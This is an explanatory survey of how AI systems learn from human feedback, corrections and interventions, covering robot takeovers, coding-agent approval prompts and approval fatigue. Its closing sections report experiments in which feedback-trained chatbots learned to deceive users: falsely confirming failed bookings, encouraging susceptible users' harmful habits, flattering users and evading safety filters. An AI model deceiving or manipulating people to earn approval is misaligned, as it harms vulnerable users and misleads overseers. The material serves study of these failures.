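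Li and colleagues address this by sorting corrections before training. Their system, SLIFT, first splits a reply into separate points. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation and then writes that it contains a factual error, is too long and should have used a kitchen analogy, and also asks for a poem about something else. SLIFT assigns each point to one of three groups:

- Fix: every fully valid answer to the original request must meet this requirement. The factual error and the length belong here.
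- Spec: some valid answers meet it and others don't. The analogy belongs here, because a good explanation could do without one.
- Null: the point gives no reliable guidance on the original request. The poem belongs here.

Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in real users' replies as Fix (general requirements), 43% as Spec (optional preferences) and 38% as Null (irrelevant). Training on whole replies would have mixed each general requirement with about two optional preferences and two irrelevant points. The same model sorts the corrections and learns from them, so it has only its own knowledge to check whether a user's factual correction is true. A separate AI judge agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels in a sample from real users.

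SLIFT then trains two small sets of added weights. The first, the Generalist, writes the first draft of every answer. It is trained on the Fix points by self-distillation, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The second, the Specialist, uses the Spec points to learn when a draft would benefit from an optional improvement. It reads the request and the draft, then either leaves the draft alone or writes brief guidance, which the Generalist uses to revise the draft once.

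The table compares SLIFT with self-distillation on whole replies and with three altered versions of SLIFT, all trained on the same real conversations:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Ministral 14B, IFEval | Ministral 14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Self-distillation on whole replies | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
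| SLIFT, with Spec points taught as general rules | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| SLIFT, with Spec points discarded | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT, with no examples of leaving a draft alone | 72.2 | 46.4 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Teaching optional preferences as general rules removed most of Qwen3-8B's gains, and discarding those preferences worked better. For Ministral, the choice between the two made little difference. Both models followed instructions much worse than before training if the Specialist was trained without examples of drafts that needed no change. Learning when not to apply a preference was therefore at least as important as learning the preference. In the full version, the Specialist changed only about 12% to 13% of Ministral's answers on these two tests.

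Sorting may not explain all of SLIFT's advantage over self-distillation on whole replies. SLIFT also penalises departures from the original model and uses a learning rate ten times as high, and Li and colleagues did not test either difference separately.

SLIFT separates general requirements from preferences that suit certain tasks, but it does not record which user holds a preference. In one case, a user asked for an email to a manager about a dashboard, and the first draft covered everything. The Specialist had it shortened and two questions put into bullet points to suit a busy manager. An AI judge preferred the revision, but the user had not asked for bullet points and might not have wanted them.

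### Learning from the finished work

Users can also fix an answer themselves, which shows what it should have been. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to improve code completion in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud.

When CodeBuddy suggests code, Echo records the code before and after the cursor and tracks what appears between them as the programmer accepts, edits or replaces the suggestion. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats the code then in the gap as the correct answer. A language model trims this to the part that would have made a sensible suggestion at the time, and other checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data. Developers then train the completion model to produce the code that remains.

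Some of the training examples are empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best, because with more empty ones the model made suggestions too rarely.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of their code written by the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. These figures come from a monthly before-and-after comparison, not an A/B test, and the team kept changing its method during that time. Acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms but the model's share of the code rose by only 9%, so the new model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, as Cursor Tab did. The increase in the model's share of the code still suggests that acceptance did not rise simply because the model withheld suggestions.

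All the corrections came from programmers at Tencent Cloud, but the model trained with Echo also had a higher acceptance rate among external users, at 37.6% compared with 25.0% for the earlier model. It did better in every programming language reported. This is encouraging evidence that many code corrections apply widely, although Dong and colleagues do not describe how they assigned users to the two models.

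Applying every correction to everyone has risks, however. Echo can learn a company's unpublished business logic, which the team considers an advantage, but a model shared with outsiders could reveal some of that logic. The finished code may also be a quick workaround that the programmer meant to replace, a problem the team acknowledges it has yet to solve.

### Learning lessons about a task

A correction can also apply to everyone who does a particular task. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tested a way to learn such lessons from experience. A model reads records of its own attempts and adds lessons to a list after each one. It is instructed to write only lessons that would also help in other cases. Training then teaches the model to answer without the list as it would with it. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

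The tests involved no people. Models played two simple puzzle games without being told the rules and received a text description of each move's result. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of puzzles at first. Training on raw records of past games raised this only to 7.8%, while training on the extracted lessons raised it to 21.4%. The raw records contained the same information, but mixed with details of particular puzzles.

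A model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a larger model. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 7.3% before training, 22.7% after training on lessons from a 4-billion-parameter model, and 31.1% after training on its own lessons. The researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies were too difficult for the smaller one.

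Training on a task can damage a model's other skills, so the team also tracked how well the small model followed instructions. This ability stayed close to its original level when the model trained on answers it had written itself (on-policy data), but declined when it imitated answers written with access to the lessons. On-policy data therefore helped confine the change to the task.

Puzzle rules are the same for every player, so these experiments don't address the hardest question about scope, which is whether a lesson learned from some users applies to others. If an office assistant extracted lessons from its users' replies, some would describe the task and others would describe the habits of one department. Because the lessons are readable text before the model trains on them, a developer could remove any that apply too narrowly, which is much harder after training. Dong and colleagues'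 system trains on the lessons without such a review, and they did not test adding one.

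## Approving, interrupting and correcting a system while it acts

Most of the feedback described so far reaches a system after it has finished an answer or a task. People can also step in earlier, by refusing a command before it runs, stopping an agent halfway through a job, or taking over a robot's controls. Stepping in can prevent harm, and the system can use the record of it to learn what to do differently.

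### Labelling the learner's own situations

A simple way to teach a machine a skill is to record an expert and train a model to copy what the expert did in each situation. But experts make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a model to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. When Mario ended up right against an obstacle, he often stayed stuck because the training data didn't cover that position.

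Their solution was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a model learns to imitate the expert.
2. The model performs the task and gets into situations of its own.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, train a new model on everything, and return to step 2.

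Ross and colleagues also proved how much this can help in the worst case. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the model's action differs from the expert's. For plain imitation, the extra cost of using the model instead of the expert is at most:

T²ε

The model can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. That mistake may put it in unfamiliar situations, where it could keep making mistakes for up to T more steps. For DAgger, the limit is roughly:

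uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, plain imitation makes at most 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, or one at every step. For DAgger with u = 1, the limit is about one mistake, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Plain imitation will usually do better than its worst case. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction, so errors carry forward. At the same error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

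The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because the two error rates cover different situations. A 1% error rate may be harder to reach in the messier situations a model creates than in the expert's. The advantage also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the two limits equal.

In a racing game whose track floats in space, a human expert supplied the steering. Models trained by plain imitation kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the expert drove, because the laps were all alike. DAgger added one lap of new labels per round and, after 15 rounds, produced a model that never fell off.

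### Robots that learn from takeovers

People find it awkward to keep naming the right steering angle while a machine drives. In HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, the person watches and takes the controls when the machine drives badly. The model then learns to imitate these corrections.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses takeovers differently. An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and corrects it with a 3D mouse. The robot also learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, and receives a reward only when an image classifier labels the task complete. The corrections guide its search for a solution, but it can find a better one than the operator's.

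The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of corrections:

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
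| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a system with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. As training went on, the operator stepped in less and eventually not at all.

The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never completed the dashboard task. It did learn to flip an object in a pan without corrections, a movement too fast for a person to usefully step in.

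Luo and colleagues warn against operators repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task themselves. The system then overestimates how promising the robot's earlier position was, because it attributes the human's success to that position.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined takeovers with practice in a much larger model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) first trained a separate model to estimate how close the robot was to finishing its task. It used those estimates to label each recorded action as good or bad, trained the robot on all the labelled actions, and then told the robot to produce good ones.

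This more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failure rate. Each of the two training rounds for cardboard boxes used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert's interventions. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Two rounds of practice without any corrections raised output on T-shirts and shorts by 50%.

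The box results don't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of practice. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot discover solutions. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts can't make corrections of consistent quality or use them to improve details such as speed.

### How good the corrections are

Amin and colleagues nevertheless labelled every correction as good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The supervisors' corrections were often worse than a well-trained robot's actions, and worse than human demonstrations. The corrections also often followed a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of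 mixed quality for similar reasons.

People took over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps, rather than after a single bad action. A takeover therefore comes some time after the mistake that made it necessary, and the correction shows how to recover from the mistake but not how to avoid it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method gives the robot a bonus for actions like the human's, but does not force it to copy them. With a simple bonus, reinforcement learning would pass credit back to earlier steps, and the robot would learn to get into the kind of trouble that brings a human to help. The method therefore keeps the bonus out of the estimates used to judge earlier steps. Its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

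*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a headset display that shows a robot's planned movement in the real workspace, so the operator can take over before the robot carries it out. The system pairs the rejected plan with the operator's correction, which gives it a comparison much like those in RLHF.

### How much human time takeovers need

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, retrained a two-armed robot in the same session that an operator corrected it. The robot received new weights after every five successful attempts, and each of four tasks took less than an hour. It learned to insert a screwdriver bit from 21.6 minutes of recorded movement, and the operator controlled it for only 3.7% of that time, or about 48 seconds.

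The operator still had to watch the whole session, reset the task and confirm each success, so the human work took much longer than 48 seconds. Updating during the session mainly brought improvements sooner and made little difference to the final result. A robot that collected data for the same time and trained afterwards did as well on one task and completed one or two fewer of its 20 attempts on the others.

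Gu and colleagues also trained the robot on the stretches in which nobody took over, with labels showing whether the human or the robot was in control. The robot then completed 80% of the steps in the screwdriver task, compared with 67.5% when it learned only from the human's stretches and 65% when it learned from both without labels. These differences are uncertain because each version had 20 trials.

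Several projects try to spread one person's attention across many robots. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its experience and its operators' corrections to one central model, and every robot receives the updates. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Sirius-Fleet, which predicts when a robot is about to fail and calls in a human. It calls in humans less often as the robots improve, but it can't do so for failures it doesn't predict. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learned from one another's attempts without continued human correction, and success generally rose with fleet size.

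### Software agents that ask for permission

A coding agent can delete a folder in less than a second, too quickly for anyone to take over. Many agents therefore ask before they act. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or file change.

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), as summarised by Blockchain News, reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

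These two changes are consistent, because a user who is asked to approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. More interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users watch more closely. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start. Anthropic adds that some people change the default setting to suit their preferences once they know the product.

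Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So people can interrupt more as they gain experience, even while a better agent needs less help overall.

### What approval catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one command in 100 deserved to be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they do push back on some requests.

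Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being assessed but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

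An automatic check, which uses a model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but it probably exaggerates the weakness because the testers were working in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test. Without that figure, readers can't tell how useful the check is, since a check that blocked every command would also catch all the dangerous ones.

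Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

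In the experiment, people approved 910 dangerous commands. A developer who used approvals as a reward in training would have taught the model that those commands were good. Refusals are rarer but more informative. A rejected plan may be even more useful, because the user has probably read it.

### Automation bias and human–AI teams

People often rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion and don't look for other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. They can also ignore good advice because they distrust machines. Either mistake can make a person with AI help less accurate than the AI alone.

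Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which counts roughly how many standard deviations separate two averages:

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
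| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the human-AI team did worse than its better member would have done alone. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are useful should compare the reviewed system with the AI alone. Comparing it with unaided people will usually make the team look good, even if the reviewers make the AI's decisions worse.

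In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

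Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. However, the experiments predate today's models. AI has since improved at many tasks, so more reviewers may now be in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most of it gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session without finding out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which people found out.

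Explanations seemed to help only when people learned the outcomes. When people got explanations but didn't learn the outcomes, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31). When people got both, teams tended to do better than that member (+0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. None of the experiments varied whether people learned the outcomes, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

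### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can improve a system's decisions only if they have enough time, the right information, the competence to judge and the power to stop the action. A law requiring a human in the loop does not provide any of these.

If a programmer gets 200 approval prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to understand each one, careful review takes 50 minutes. Most people will read faster instead, and the testers' falling refusal rate suggests that they will then refuse fewer requests. Robot operators have little time for each decision, because a robot may have carried out part of a bad movement before anyone can see where it is heading.

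The reviewer also needs to see what the action will affect, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a month's work. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should also learn how earlier decisions turned out. Otherwise, a programmer who approves a command can't tell whether the decision was sound or just happened to cause no harm.

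A person's competence has to be measured on the specific task. A senior engineer may be much better than an agent at judging a system's design but worse at noticing one dangerous option in a long command. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest giving people the decisions they make better than the AI, instead of asking them to check everything. But only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

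Finally, stopping a system must also cancel the actions it has already planned or started. The robot that Gu and colleagues trained plans 50 movements at a time and could carry on with an old plan after a takeover, so their software deletes the queued movements whenever control switches. A software agent needs a similar way to end its background jobs when the user presses stop. Reviewers must also be free to stop the system. If a manager complains about every delay, the safest choice for the reviewer is to approve.

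### Approving each step or watching

Requiring a person to approve every step offers the most control in principle, but in practice it spreads their attention over hundreds of harmless actions. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands in a week, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviews all of them and catches 10% of the dangerous ones will stop one. If an automatic check instead picks out 30 commands, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the person reads those 30 carefully enough to catch two-thirds of the nine, they will stop six. The check misses the tenth dangerous command, which runs without anyone seeing it, so the result depends on the check as well as the person.

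Watching a system and intervening when needed works best when mistakes develop slowly and can be undone. An operator can see a robot folding a towel badly, take over and start again. But an operator can't interrupt a database deletion or a payment that has already gone through, so a person should approve such actions in advance. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automatic check is on.

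The same agent can work with occasional checks or with approval of each action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but approves each action when the agent reviews a colleague's code, where a mistake would affect other people. This is a company's account of one satisfied user. Another compromise is for the user to approve a plan before the work starts, making one considered decision instead of hundreds of quick ones.

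The two arrangements also produce different training data. A refusal shows only that an action was wrong, while a takeover shows what to do instead. But an observer gives no signal most of the time, and that silence is as ambiguous as it is in a chat. Gu and colleagues could use the stretches without a takeover as training data because the operator confirmed at the end that the task had succeeded. When an engineer glances at four sessions in turn, developers would need a separate check of the finished work before treating the engineer's silence as approval.

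## Sycophancy and manipulation learned from feedback

When an engineer approves an agent's command or a user clicks thumbs-up, this shows only that they were satisfied with what they saw. Training on such reactions teaches a system to satisfy people. Usually that means better work, but an answer can also earn approval by pleasing, misleading or changing the person who judges it. The best-known result is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

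### Why approval can reward the wrong answer

People like being agreed with, so someone who asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding may prefer "you did what was best for you" to a suggestion that they apologise.

Evaluators and users also judge an answer before its consequences appear. A user may thank an assistant in March for a confident answer about tax and discover in November that it was wrong.

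Often they can't see everything the system did, which is why Kongsilp's simulated airline customers praised failed work.

A system can also influence what people want later. If a lonely user comes to prefer a chatbot's company to their friends' company, the user may rate the chatbot more highly because their preferences have changed, even if its answers are no better.

These causes need different remedies. Asking for a rating in November would catch the tax mistake, but waiting eight months to ask the lonely user would only give their preferences more time to change.

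Training makes approved answers more likely, whatever earned the approval, as it did with Composer's needless questions and the goodbyes of Meta's assistant.

### Why a few users can be enough

Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they are tempted to start gambling again. Of these, 980 mostly want to hear a warning: 70% of them would approve of a cautious answer and 10% of an encouraging one. The other 20 are looking for permission: 30% would approve of caution and 90% of encouragement. The chatbot could respond in three ways:

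| Policy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution everyone | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encourage everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourage only the 20 | 686 | 18 | 704 |

A model that can't tell susceptible users from other users gets the most approval by cautioning everyone, but one that can tell them apart gains 12 approvals by giving 20 susceptible users harmful encouragement. Its guesses don't have to be very accurate. Encouragement raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points with a susceptible user and lowers it by 60 with anyone else, so it raises expected approval in any group where more than half the users are susceptible.

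The developers would see approval rise from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement. If they read 100 conversations at random, they would have a 13% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user.

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training would produce such policies. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

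In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both sets with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual approved or rejected answers and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. The updated model then held the next round of conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

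| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
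| Politics | Asks about a political issue in a way that reveals their own view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Training larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

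In the booking setting, users could not see the error message and tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if there had been no error, or to discourage the user, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone seeking help would reward bad advice, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Background notes described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned this when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

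Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. Scores often stayed about the same after training, and in the 2% experiment the differences disappeared. General benchmarks contain few conversations with the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but this result suggests that reading a model's stated reasons is a poor way to detect the problem.

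### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every training round. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. But it improved benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have believed the problem was shrinking.

GPT-4o mini then filtered out training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. Different versions used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

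In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. Users who are persuaded to stay home may never suspect anything, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they reached the airport.

In therapy and politics, filtering failed because the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline answers that passed, even though the judge detected most of the harmful ones. In booking and advice, it failed because the judge often missed the harm.

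### How much simulated users can show

One objection is that no real person took part and some details were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Repeatedly releasing harmful models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They add that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also cite a separate experiment in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

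The reply is convincing about what could happen, but the risk in practice remains uncertain. The simulated user scored every answer, while the developers in Google's study rated only 0.6% of turns. At that rate, if 2% of users were susceptible, a million conversations would yield about 120 ratings from the users the model would have to learn to recognise. A very large product could collect enough of these ratings, but a small one probably couldn't. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because no user can object to an error they can't see.

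Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how far the result generalises. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the therapy, advice and politics settings, with half the users susceptible. Larger models were much less likely to target susceptible users with harmful answers in the therapy setting, but more likely to do so in the advice and politics settings.

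In the therapy setting, the researchers described the chatbot as a therapist and stated explicitly that certain users were vulnerable. In the advice setting, a model had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted validation. When the researchers gave the advice chatbot the role of a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly worse. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

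Safety training did provide some protection in therapy. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method may also have helped, because it compared five answers to the same message and so could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, where one rare harmful answer could have a strong effect. Eshuijs and colleagues also used simulated users, and their models were old by 2026.

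### What people prefer

Experiments show that people do prefer sycophantic responses. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

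Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

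Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI significantly changed how people judged the conflict.

These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show whether people were drawn to agreement or put off by criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. After 500 people talked to unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. This was well above the third expected by chance, though nearly half preferred a version that didn't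 automatically agree. Those who chose the agreeable version tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned the agreeable chatbot ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. This difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

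A model that agrees more with users doesn't always get more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4 mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default model. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the mild version with 44.7% and the strong version with 8.7%.

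In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 and with the default at 4.41, and also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. If this pattern holds generally, training on ratings would tend to make a model less firm than the objective version but would do little to make it extremely sycophantic.

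The instructions changed both whether the objective version disagreed and how it did so, so it may have lost points for its manner rather than for disagreeing. Some users also notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that some people no longer trusted its evaluations, while others valued its support in difficult times.

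### Ratings from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tension in actual use of Anthropic's Claude. They used a model to find conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analysed.

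In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, often because they had expressed regret. Users can therefore rate bad advice poorly, but only once they recognise it as bad.

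These are correlations, and the same users might have rated a better answer even higher. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the reward model's scores did not noticeably favour such answers, as users appeared to, or penalise them.

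### Remedies and what each one fixes

Delayed ratings address the problem of judging too early. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after an answer and asking for feedback only once the outcome is known. In the tax example, an evaluator would see the penalty notice before rating the answer. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that hindsight generally reduces misalignment. But simulated outcomes can be wrong, and real ones may take months to appear. Waiting also doesn't help someone who never finds out that their new belief is false.

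Outcome checks can catch failures that users can't see. A database query would have exposed every false booking that Williams and colleagues' model reported. But the check must cover the whole task. If it only compares claimed bookings with real ones, an assistant that talks people out of travelling will pass, so developers would also have to count how many users asked for a booking and left without one. For other tasks, such as giving advice about a friendship, there may be no record of the outcome to check.

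Evaluators who are not the model's users have no personal stake in hearing that they were right. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses as it can with a user. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. Independent review also partly protects against users who give misleading feedback to make a model behave badly. The evaluators should read conversations from the live product, including those of small groups of users, because general benchmarks can miss behaviour that targets only some users.

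Developers can also reward truthfulness directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions methods that add specific rewards against deception. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such training requires a definition of truth and can reward deception that is harder to detect, much as filtering did in the booking experiment.

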